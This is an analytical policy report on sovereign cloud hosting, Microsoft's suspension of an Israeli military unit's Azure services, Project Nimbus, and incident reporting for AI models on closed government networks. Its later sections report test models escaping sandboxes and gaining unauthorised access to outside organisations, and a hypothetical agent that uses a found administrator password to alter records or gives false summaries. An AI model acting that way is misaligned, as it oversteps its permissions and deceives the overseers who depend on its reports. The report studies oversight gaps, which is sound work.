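Delos depends on Microsoft for new software and on OpenAI for new models, and sanctions could stop both. In November 2025 Delos signed an agreement with Microsoft to keep its services going if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025). Delos also formed an alliance with Bleu, a French cloud based on Microsoft technology, for mutual help in a serious crisis.

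A contract can't exempt Microsoft from American law. If sanctions forbade all assistance, Delos would have to rely on the software, documentation and expertise it already had. OpenAI made no promise comparable to Microsoft's when it announced the partnership. A copy of its model inside Delos might keep working, but only OpenAI could train a successor.

Some German officials already use OpenAI's models without a sovereign cloud of this kind. The district of Bergstraße, in Hesse, gives about 1,600 employees an assistant from Deutsche Telekom that runs on Azure OpenAI in European data centres. Building inspectors use it to find the important points in files of several hundred pages, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Kreis Bergstraße brings AI to field work* (2026).

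Microsoft can monitor and suspend that service much as it would for other commercial customers. Twenty of the district's 22 municipalities also use the assistant, and the municipal administrations share one account environment. If Microsoft can't tell them apart, they might all lose access because of one town's misuse.

The German federal government chose European companies for its AI platform. Deutsche Telekom and SAP won the leading place in the contract, and Telekom will host the platform on its own infrastructure, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government* (2026). cloudmagazin (2026) reported that no large American cloud company received any part of the contract. The contract determines who runs the platform, but an American developer's model could still run on it.

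### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with a first region in Brandenburg, Germany. Amazon owns it through a German parent company that AWS set up for the purpose (AWS described it as having "independent governance"). Three of the five new advisory board members that Amazon announced at the launch were its own employees.

The separation is more convincing in daily operation than in ownership. According to AWS News (2026), only EU residents or citizens located in the EU run the cloud, customers' content and metadata stay there, and technical controls block access from elsewhere. The cloud also has its own certificate authority, which lets a customer's software verify that it has reached the real service. Its name servers, which translate web addresses into network locations, use only European domain endings, according to Amazon. An American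 order aimed at the company that manages ".com" therefore shouldn't make the cloud unreachable.

These measures would stop an engineer in Seattle from fetching a ministry's files, but they don't stop an American court from ordering Amazon to get the files from its German subsidiary. The German managers could answer that European law forbids the transfer, and the outcome might depend on whether the court thought Amazon controlled the data in practice. A ministry that held its own encryption keys would be better protected, since Amazon could then hand over stored data only in encrypted form.

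Customers reach the models through Bedrock, as they do in AWS's American regions. Amazon announced that it would add its own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI in the following months, according to Fröhlich and Söldner in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*. In practice, OpenAI can't withdraw an open-weight model from AWS, because AWS holds a complete copy.

AWS probably does the monitoring. Its guide to Bedrock in the sovereign cloud lists only the choice of models and features as differences from other regions. If abuse detection works the same way as in those regions, AWS enforces the developer's rules as well as its own. Elsewhere, AWS may share classifier metrics with developers. But if it counts these metrics as customer metadata, they have to stay in the EU, and a developer in San Francisco would not receive them.

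Anthropic's strongest models would be an awkward fit for a European sovereign cloud. AWS staff may normally read flagged traffic to Claude Fable 5.1. AWS could hire reviewers in Europe to do this, but it also promises "Zero Operator Access" with Mantle, a system for running models on Bedrock. That promise would be hard to keep for conversations that an employee may have to read.

### Microsoft's disconnected private cloud

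With Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud, a public body can own the machines and employ the administrators. It buys approved hardware and installs Azure Local, Microsoft's software for running cloud services on a customer's own site. It can then operate without any connection to Microsoft. Foundry Local, the part that runs AI models, became generally available on 17 November (Microsoft, 2026).

Prompts and logs stay on the customer's machines. According to *Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud*, a post on the personal blog schneider.im, telemetry (the automatic reports software sends its maker) and updates also move inside the customer's boundary. Microsoft therefore has no prompts, logs or telemetry to read and no account to switch off.

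Microsoft's *What is Foundry Local on Azure Local?* says the customer can choose a model from Microsoft's catalogue or load one from its own store. The catalogue contains Microsoft, partner, open-weight and open-source models, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud, AI capabilities*. It isn't clear whether the partner models include OpenAI's closed GPT models. Allowing this would be risky for OpenAI, because a customer with the weights on its own disks might copy them.

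Microsoft's documentation for a related version of Foundry Local, which runs on a single user's device, states that the product terms and each model's licence govern its use (Microsoft). The same is probably true on Azure Local, but only the customer can check whether its staff obey those terms. Microsoft's new guardrail feature, still in preview, also lets customers apply "the guardrail model of their choice". A ministry could choose one that screens for things Microsoft's own filters miss, such as the profiling of residents, or one that catches very little.

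Another preview feature lets a customer move a connected installation to local control without interrupting its work. A ministry that feared sanctions could disconnect before they took effect. A police force that expected Microsoft to suspend it for misuse could do the same, unless its licence or software eventually expired.

The French trade publication LeMagIT argues in *Microsoft intègre l’IA dans Azure en local* (2026) that the product helps to keep systems running but leaves customers exposed to American law, and that Bleu remains the only sovereign option. The legal objection seems too strong for data in a fully disconnected cloud, because Microsoft can't hand over data it doesn't have. It is stronger for supply, because the US government could forbid Microsoft to deliver security fixes or renew licences, and a disconnected cloud that gets no fixes becomes less safe over time. Bleu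 and Delos also depend on Microsoft's code, so they share part of this problem.

### The same switch for sanctions and misuse

Most of the protections that these clouds offer take something away from the developer.

| Protection for the customer | Interference it hinders | Control that the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Only European staff run the cloud | Foreign engineers reading or altering the system | Review of flagged prompts by its own team abroad |
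| Prompts and logs stay in the EU | Disclosure to American authorities | Reports of misuse |
| The customer holds the encryption keys | Secret reading of stored data | Later review without the customer's consent |
| The cloud works without outside connections | A shut-off from abroad | Suspension of an account |
| The customer keeps its own copy of the model | A stop to supplies | Withdrawal of a faulty or dangerous version |

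The conflict is hardest to avoid with suspension. Suppose a German ministry uses an OpenAI model to build profiles of asylum seekers, in breach of OpenAI's rules. A remote switch would let OpenAI stop this, but it would also let OpenAI stop the ministry's lawful work, and sanctions might force it to. The power still has some value, since Microsoft's later action against an Israeli military unit shows that suppliers sometimes cut off a state customer over misuse.

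Engineers can't build a shutoff switch that works only for good reasons, but a contract could give someone else control of it. Delos, for example, could agree to suspend a customer when a German court or an independent arbitrator found a breach of OpenAI's policy. This would give OpenAI a remedy that the US government couldn't easily take over. The process would be slow, and someone would still have to notice the breach. None of the three suppliers has announced such an arrangement.

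The conflict over access to data is milder. Under Microsoft's Data Guardian, residents of Europe oversee some remote access to European systems by the company's engineers. A tamper-evident log records what the engineers do, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Expands Sovereign Cloud Capabilities, Adds EU Data Oversight* (2026). Neither measure necessarily prevents Microsoft from checking for abuse, and together they make secret snooping much harder. They don't help a customer that Microsoft has to cut off, so a ministry that fears sanctions may still want the disconnected version.

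A town hall that uses a model to summarise planning files can probably accept weak outside enforcement, because it answers to auditors, a data-protection authority and courts, and the likely misuse is petty. Weak enforcement matters more for police forces and intelligence services, which have more reason to want isolation and can do more harm with a model that nobody outside is monitoring.

### A Mistral model on a ministry's own machines

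Mistral, a French developer, publishes the weights of some of its models. If a ministry installed one on its own servers with non-American software, no American supplier would hold its data or run its service. US sanctions might still make replacement chips harder to buy, but the ministry could keep using the model.

Mistral would have no more control over that ministry than Nvidia has over an army that runs Nemotron. Its one advantage is that, if it ever learned of the breach, it could bring a complaint about its licence under European law without appearing to act for a foreign power.

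A French model doesn't provide this independence when an American company hosts it, because protection against the American government depends more on the operator's nationality than the developer's. Microsoft began offering Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026, the day of its general release, and said it was the first cloud provider to do so (Microsoft (2026)). A German agency that uses the model through Microsoft still depends on the company for access, and the company still has to obey American sanctions.

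European suppliers can't count on government business either. *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* (Gerke, 2026) reports that Germany withdrew in 2026 from a planned framework contract with Mistral and SAP.

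## Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli military unit and the Nimbus contract

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had reported that Israeli military intelligence was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This is the clearest known case of a cloud operator enforcing its terms against a state's military, and Microsoft did it without reading the customer's data. European ministries worry that a foreign provider could use the same power to cut them off. Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the right to cut off Israel in this way when they signed Project Nimbus, their cloud contract with the country.

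### The archive on Azure

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly comparable to the NSA. In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published a joint investigation of the unit, based on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit on a "customized and segregated area" of Azure.

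Unit 8200 could store the calls of millions of people on Azure, compared with those of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, and its servers in Ireland and Israel held smaller amounts. The journalists couldn't tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

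Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. The unit also used Azure to transcribe and translate what it collected, and could then compare the results with the army's own AI targeting systems, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

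Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, that it had known nothing about surveillance of civilians, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. The army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data at all. The army's denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found the following month.

### Why Microsoft missed it in May

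Microsoft had already investigated its Israeli business once. The Associated Press had reported that internal company data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200 (Manila Bulletin, 2025). In May 2025, Microsoft acknowledged that it had sold advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025). After interviewing dozens of employees, examining documents and hiring an outside firm, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, and no breach of its terms.

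Microsoft said it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or see into Israel's government cloud, which other companies supply. Neither limit explains the mistake, because the data was in Microsoft's own data centres.

A better explanation is that some employees didn't tell the investigators what they knew. Several of the engineers who worked with Unit 8200 had served in it. According to one intelligence source, executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to learn exactly what the data was, but they knew the unit had run out of space for audio files, and "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) concludes that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least.

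Some of these employees may have had a legal duty to keep quiet. Microsoft has since begun re-examining how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States, which suggests that secrecy obligations were part of the problem.

The question Microsoft asked in May was also harder to answer, because it is nearly impossible to establish from office records whether a cloud service contributed to someone's death. The August investigation gave the company a specific unit, country and kind of data to look for. Microsoft called these "additional and precise allegations", and on 15 August it announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants.

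### What business records can show

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians, but the company promises not to open customers' files in an investigation like this one. The second review therefore relied on financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that these records supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting". They included evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

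Billing records show which account used which service, how much, and usually in which region, because a cloud operator needs those details to charge the customer. Emails show what the customer asked the engineers to build. The leaked documents, for example, recorded that Unit 8200 intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including secret and top-secret material. According to IHRB, the Guardian also alleged that Microsoft gave Israeli intelligence units about 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war, and a company normally keeps records of work on that scale.

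Billing records don't show whether the files contain recorded calls, whose calls they are, or whether an officer used a particular recording to choose a target. Thousands of terabytes could equally be drone video or backups, and a translation service costs the same for intercepted calls as for captured manuals. The Decoder points out that neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the data, so they did not establish what it contained or how the army used it.

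The journalists' sources could explain what the data was for, and Microsoft could check their account against its records of storage and services. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which drew on people outside the company who had "information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those commitments explain only part of Microsoft's failure to find the misuse, because The Guardian also relied on internal Microsoft documents, which the company could have read without breaking any promise to a customer. In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026) argues that Microsoft's human rights checks should have found the misuse before a newspaper did.

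Microsoft acted without conclusive proof, and Smith said only that the evidence supported parts of the reporting. In a later statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft wrote more definitely that some of the ministry's use "violated our terms of service". According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been permissible.

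This puts the burden on the customer, which knows what its files contain. An operator that refuses to read content may have no better option, but a wrongly accused intelligence agency might have to reveal secret work to clear itself.

### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions belonging to the ministry, including some storage and AI services. Smith didn't name Unit 8200 in the announcement. Access Now and other rights groups later complained in a joint letter that Microsoft hadn't disclosed which services it had suspended and which remained active. Microsoft's June 2026 summary doesn't list them either, so it is unclear whether the disabled AI services included OpenAI's models.

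Microsoft kept its cybersecurity work for Israel, and its June summary still lists Azure and AI services, including translation, among those it provides to the ministry. Office and Windows licences also continued, according to the Israeli newspaper Globes, as cited by The Decoder. The targeted suspension let Microsoft act against one use without ending its dealings with the whole military. OpenAI's published terms with the Pentagon do not include this kind of suspension.

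The cut-off probably didn't destroy the archive. The Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the newspaper's first article, and its sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to AWS. Access Now refers to an allegation that Microsoft helped with the transfer. The unit had seven weeks between the article and the cut-off, so Microsoft may have disabled storage that was already empty or nearly empty.

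The decision still had downsides for both sides. In 2023, Microsoft estimated that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Globes reports that the ministry has moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google and wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in 2026 along with several managers responsible for governance, and Microsoft's French subsidiary took over supervising the Israeli office. According to Globes, headquarters had investigated whether the Israeli office was open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

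Microsoft plans to review national security contracts more carefully before signing, tighten its handling of security clearances, revisit its policies as circumstances change, give staff better guidance, and let them report concerns anonymously. These changes should make it harder for a local office to withhold information from headquarters. None gives Microsoft a new technical way to detect misuse, so it will still depend on people to report it.

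### What Google and Amazon reportedly agreed to

Google and Amazon signed the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract in 2021, initially for seven years. The companies built data centres in Israel, and the contract covers Israeli government agencies, security services and military units. The Guardian obtained leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a final version of the contract, and reported on them in October 2025 with the same two partners.

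According to those documents, Google and Amazon may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service or the companies later change their policies. A company that restricted use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. According to a government memo, the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract.

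This goes further than the lawful-use terms in the Pentagon's contracts, which might still let a supplier suspend a customer that breaks the law. Nimbus reportedly bars the supplier from suspending Israel even for a clear breach of the supplier's rules. The law that limits Israel's use is Israeli law, which Israel could change.

Israel also wanted to be told if a foreign court ordered either company to hand over Israeli data. Courts often forbid a company to tell the customer about such an order. The contract reportedly requires the company to signal the order with a payment in shekels based on that country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Israeli officials noted that this "might collide" with American law.

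Amazon denied having any process to get around its confidentiality obligations, and Google called the suggestion that it would evade the law "categorically wrong". Neither said whether it had ever used the code. On suspension, Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted and maintained that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. Amazon said that it doesn't discuss customers without their consent and has no "visibility into their workloads". The Finance Ministry called the suggestion that Israel makes companies break the law baseless, but confirmed that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

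If the leaked documents are accurate, Google's answer is true only in a narrow sense. A policy does govern the Nimbus contract, but The Intercept (2024) had already found that it is an "adjusted" policy that Google and Israel drafted together, not the one on Google's website. Google has also described Nimbus as "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence, according to KQED. But Israeli security sources told the journalists that the army had made extensive use of Nimbus infrastructure.

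Google apparently understood before it signed the contract that it couldn't control what Israel and its military would do with the technology. It acknowledged this in a confidential report described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). A passage from the same documents, reproduced in *Israel created a classified team inside Google*, describes a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive information from Israel that they couldn't share with Google. If one of them learned of a breach, Google's managers might therefore never hear about it.

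Israel had a reasonable motive for the ban on suspension. A government that moves its hospital, tax and air defence systems onto a supplier's computers can't safely let the supplier's employees or shareholders decide whether those systems keep running. But a narrower clause could have protected those services and still allowed the companies to suspend a surveillance programme after an independent arbitrator ruled against it.

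### Why Microsoft acted and the others haven't

The most obvious difference is that Microsoft never signed a special agreement like Nimbus, so its standard terms applied to the ministry and allowed it to suspend services. According to The Wire, Google and Amazon won Nimbus over Microsoft partly because they accepted Israel's conditions. A government that wants freedom from a supplier's rules can make that a condition of the sale, and the contract then tends to go to companies willing to give up enforcing them.

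The location of the data also mattered. The calls were stored in ordinary commercial data centres in Europe, where Microsoft controlled the accounts and was exposed to European law. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. IHRB reports that this legal exposure alarmed Microsoft. But Google's and Amazon's data centres in Israel were meant to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach.

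The effect of pressure from employees and investors is harder to judge. Microsoft staff protested for months under the name No Azure for Apartheid, and the company fired two of them after one interrupted its anniversary celebration, according to TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services*. In July 2025, 60 investors demanded a review of how Microsoft monitors customers for misuse of AI. Their $80 million in shares was a tiny stake in the company.

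Microsoft didn't cut anything off until the August investigation, so the protests alone weren't enough, though they may have made the evidence harder to dismiss when it came. Google and Amazon also faced criticism from staff and investors but kept supplying Israel. EFF, a digital rights group, says Amazon ignored its letters about Nimbus, while Google repeatedly promised to reply but took no meaningful action.

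Because Google and Amazon run the Nimbus service, they could probably still cut off an Israeli agency if they were willing to break the contract and pay the penalties. That would be very expensive, but an air gap can make enforcement physically impossible without help from inside.

Lawfare describes Microsoft's action as a private "kill switch" over state surveillance and argues that such power brings new responsibilities. Microsoft has met some of these by announcing its decision, giving the ministry a chance to respond and publishing a summary of the outcome. But it chose the investigators, judged the evidence and did not disclose which services it disabled, so outsiders can't tell whether it did too much or too little.

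### The same search behind an air gap

Microsoft leaves most detection of misuse in Azure Government to the customer. A review like Covington's should still be possible there, because Microsoft can examine its own billing records and emails without reading prompts.

In a classified region, the operator still has to charge for what the agency uses, so some record of consumption presumably reaches its ordinary offices. It isn't publicly known how detailed that record is. An investigator couldn't work out which unit used which service from a bill that gave only a monthly total. The more revealing emails and design documents might be classified, and then an outside law firm would need clearances and the government's permission to read them. The supplier may have no usage records at all from a customer's own disconnected machines, which is the first blind spot that Microsoft acknowledged in May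 2025.

Misuse of a language model would also be harder to spot in billing records than an enormous audio archive. Profiling millions of people would increase the number of requests, but so would a legitimate project to translate foreign documents. Profiling a few hundred people would barely affect the bill.

Investigators would therefore depend even more on people willing to talk, who would face greater risks. An employee who gave journalists documents from an American classified region could go to prison. Microsoft's new anonymous channel would help little, because an employee couldn't lawfully put classified details into it.

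## Testing, incident reporting and repair in closed networks

A model can do damage on a government's network even if every user obeys the rules. In July 2026, two developers acknowledged incidents that involved no misuse by customers. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its software had escaped a testing environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

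Anthropic found its incidents by searching test transcripts. It has no transcripts from the Pentagon's networks, so if Claude misbehaved there, someone else would have to notice and decide to tell the company. That makes testing before delivery more important.

### Whether safety frameworks cover government versions

The large developers publish safety frameworks that set out the dangers they test for and the protections they add. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, requires a "Risk Report" every three to six months. Each report must cover all "publicly deployed" models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

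The policy's scope clause covers internal and public models but doesn't mention government versions, and Claude Gov fits neither category well. Anthropic supplies it to customers, so it isn't internal, but only people in classified environments can use it, so it is hardly public. Anthropic may voluntarily add other models to a report without committing to do so again.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic published some results from its testing of the main Claude Gov model at the time, a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had lightly retrained to refuse less in classified settings. Anthropic used an automated audit, in which one AI model probes another for bad behaviour in simulated situations.

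Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often than usual with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse. In some of these cases, Anthropic had not intended to reduce refusals. The audit found little or no change in deception and sabotage.

Anthropic gave no rates for misuse, didn't name the subjects affected and redacted part of the passage as intellectual property, so readers can't tell whether the extra compliance concerns cyberattacks, profiling or something trivial.

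Anthropic saw little cause for concern because this part of its report covers sabotage by the model, not misuse by its users. But the misuse result is the important one for enforcing a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitoring program can't block requests, so the model's own refusals may be the only thing that blocks them on a classified network.

The assessment was also light. Anthropic used only behavioural tests and ran them with a simpler set-up than its newest audits use because of "infrastructure limitations". It argued that Claude Gov is similar enough to the public Sonnet 4.5 for earlier evidence on capabilities and training to apply. That is reasonable for capabilities, but less so for refusals, which the retraining was meant to change. In 2025, Anthropic had claimed that its first Claude Gov models underwent "the same rigorous safety testing" as all its other models. It may have run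 further tests without publishing them.

In its Risk Report, Anthropic also considered whether Claude might sabotage government decisions by shaping the information that reaches officials. It judged that governments account for a large majority of the sabotage risk outside AI developers. It thought the danger low, mainly because it had found no sign of goals that would lead Claude to do this. But it admitted that its "limited visibility into government use" made it harder to test under realistic conditions for hidden behaviour planted by an adversary.

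Anthropic also listed events that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is credible evidence that a major government using Claude relies on a language model heavily enough for it to sway high-stakes decisions. The US military's use of Claude in the Iran war could be an example, unless officers checked every suggestion, but Anthropic couldn't read the records that would show whether they did. Another is the deployment of a new model where one of the report's dangers clearly applies and fewer than 25 technical staff can see how the model behaves. A small classified installation could easily meet those conditions.

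A later Risk Report, in August, raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures" but said its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low". Anthropic could revise the rating because it had learned of the incidents, but the people who write the report might never learn of a similar incident on a classified network.

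Outside review wouldn't fill this gap. Anthropic may withhold results from the public to comply with national security restrictions, though it promises to disclose that each redaction exists. External reviewers receive a fuller version, but it also omits whatever the law forbids Anthropic to share, so a reviewer without a clearance couldn't check a classified result.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also have safety frameworks, and the editions published in 2025 set thresholds mainly by what a model can do, not by who buys it. A government version that is no more capable than the public model might therefore need no new tests, even if it refuses far fewer requests. OpenAI said in February that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. None of the four appears to have published test results for a government version, so outsiders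 can't check OpenAI's statement.

### Government tests and the unpublished framework

The government could test its own versions of the models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (May 2026) reported that officials were considering a rule requiring the Pentagon to safety-test models deployed to federal, state and local governments. The executive order Trump signed in June set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The method for assessing the model's cyber capabilities is classified.

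The White House finished the framework for this process in early August and planned to share its details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), published in Defense One on 5 August, described secret safety measures that the White House was working on with AI companies. Technology companies were proposing ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts, while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. These measures may be the same framework, since officials had met the companies about it the day before. No text appears to be public, so it is unknown whether the measures cover government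 versions, require companies to report faults, or deal with repairs on closed networks.

Some of this secrecy is defensible. Publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train models to pass it and would show foreign governments what American officials worry about. But publishing the rules on who tests which model and who is told of a failure would carry neither risk. A state agency can buy the same models as a federal agency, but it can't find out from the framework whether anyone has examined its version.

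The review reportedly applies only to closed models, so it would not cover open-weight models that the Pentagon can retrain itself, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The Standard reported that Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that the United States still lacks a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of frontier models.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre also evaluates models before release. In May it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could make it harder for them to publicise a fault in a model the administration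 wants to use.

Even a thorough test before release can miss a fault that appears only after an agency connects the model to its own files and software, so someone has to report what went wrong when that happens.

### Stolen data and misbehaving models

Most reporting rules for government suppliers come from computer security. They apply when someone has compromised a system or the information in it. Newer AI laws also cover some kinds of model behaviour.

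| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What triggers a report | Does a misbehaving model count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP's incident procedure | The cloud operator, to affected agencies and federal cybersecurity officials | One hour | Actual or suspected loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Only if it exposes, alters or blocks data or services |
| DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in Pentagon contracts | The contractor, to the Pentagon | 72 hours after discovery | A compromise of a contractor's unclassified system or the defence information on it, or a harmful effect on either | Only if it has such an effect |
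| California's SB 53 | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Catastrophic harm, injury or death from loss of control or from tampering with weights, or dangerous deception of the developer | Yes, in those cases |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | The developer, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Yes, if it leads to such harm |

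If an AI agent deletes maintenance records that its user asked it only to read, the records have lost their integrity, so the security rules could apply even though no intruder was involved. But if the agent leaves the records alone and gives its user a false summary of them, neither FedRAMP's procedure nor the Pentagon's clause would clearly require a report, because nothing was stolen or damaged. A commander might still send up an unsafe aircraft because of that summary.

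The 72-hour clause also doesn't cover classified systems, where contractors with security clearances must report cyber incidents under separate rules. A developer that has handed its model to Microsoft or AWS might not operate any affected system, in which case the operator must report the incident.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to addressing the problem, but its reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that can't see a classified network may never discover one. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A loss of control that injures someone is a separate ground for reporting, so the exclusion wouldn't cover every case. Even then, a company couldn't send classified details to a state office.

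No injuries were reported from the July attacks on Hugging Face and other companies, so SB 53 may not have required a report unless a model had deceived its developer in the way the law describes. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* called for amending SB 53 to make developers monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.

The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. It therefore still covers a town hall's assistant, as well as the developer of a general-purpose model that both a town hall and an army use. It is less clear whether that developer must report a fault that has appeared only in the army's system. The Act will also require suppliers of high-risk systems, such as some used in policing and asylum decisions, to report serious incidents, but that duty has not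 taken effect yet.

These gaps leave companies considerable freedom over what to disclose. In a follow-up letter, Congressman Casar's office complained that Anthropic hadn't fully answered his questions about its incidents. He wanted to know whether it could affirm that there had been only three (there was a fourth), and what it had disclosed to government bodies and affected parties.

### A hypothetical fault in five environments

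In this invented example, a developer discovers on Monday 2 November 2026 that one of its models sometimes exceeds its instructions when it has access to tools. Commercial customers had asked the model to check stock records and list the errors. In a few dozen cases, it found an administrator's password in a shared folder, logged in and changed the records. Supply officers use the same model for the same job in Azure Government, in a classified region and on an air-gapped installation. The developer has also released the model's weights.

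In a commercial service, the developer learns of the fault first because it holds the logs. It can disable the model's tools for every customer the same day, and add a classifier to block logins the user hasn't approved. It can replace the weights once it has trained and tested a better version, without waiting for accreditation.

Searching transcripts may still miss some incidents. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that the company found its first three incidents by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August.

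Some commercial customers don't let the developer keep their logs. For them, OpenAI has previewed "Private Safety Processing", in which software analyses content held on the customer's own infrastructure, or encrypted with the customer's keys. No OpenAI employee sees the text, and OpenAI keeps only narrow signals about any abuse. A government cloud could use something similar. An air-gapped site could run the analysis too, but it would have no network connection for sending the signals to OpenAI. OpenAI designed the system to detect serious abuse, so it might need changes to recognise when a model exceeds its instructions.

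**Azure Government.** The developer has no logs here, and Microsoft makes the agency responsible for detecting misuse. If the fault had appeared here first, a supply officer would probably have noticed it, perhaps from unexplained changes in stock figures. In this example, the developer has to warn Microsoft, which has to warn its customers. It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft's contracts with developers require such a warning or set a deadline for it.

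Microsoft can withdraw the model, and an agency can stop using it. A new filter might block some of the bad logins within days. Correcting the model itself requires a new version, and GPT-5.6 reached Microsoft's government cloud two months after its commercial one. Accreditation need not take that long, because the region is already approved, and AWS put a new Claude model in its own government cloud on the day of release. Much of the wait therefore depends on the operator's priorities.

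In a classified region with cleared staff, a warning can enter the network much more easily than it can leave. The developer's notice about its commercial customers is unclassified, so a cleared engineer can carry it in and look for the same behaviour. If a supply officer saw the fault first, reporting it to the developer would be harder, because the report might reveal which unit was moving which equipment. The engineer could instead reproduce the fault outside the network with invented stock records and send the developer that version.

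The operator's cleared staff or the agency's administrators can switch the model off. OpenAI, which says it runs the safeguards around its models on the Pentagon's networks, might also be able to block the tools. Sworn evidence about Claude showed that a corrected model has to cross the air gap, and that the Pentagon and the cloud operator then test it before the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

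There is no public figure for how long an urgent correction takes. The first GPT model in Microsoft's top-secret cloud took months to authorise, but a replacement for an approved model should take less time. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models gives some idea of what the Pentagon considers quick, but an agent that changes stock records without permission could do a lot of damage in that time.

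In an air-gapped installation, only the customer's staff can find the fault in the records. The supplier may know who bought the product, but it receives no automatic report of which version is running. It can send a warning by letter or email to an office outside the network, but it depends on someone passing the warning on to the administrators.

Administrators of a closed network can shut the model down at once, but to repair it they have to carry in a new version. Their own security official decides whether the system needs a fresh approval, which might take days or months. Until the new version is in use, they must either keep using the faulty model or go without one, and a unit in the middle of an operation may well keep using it.

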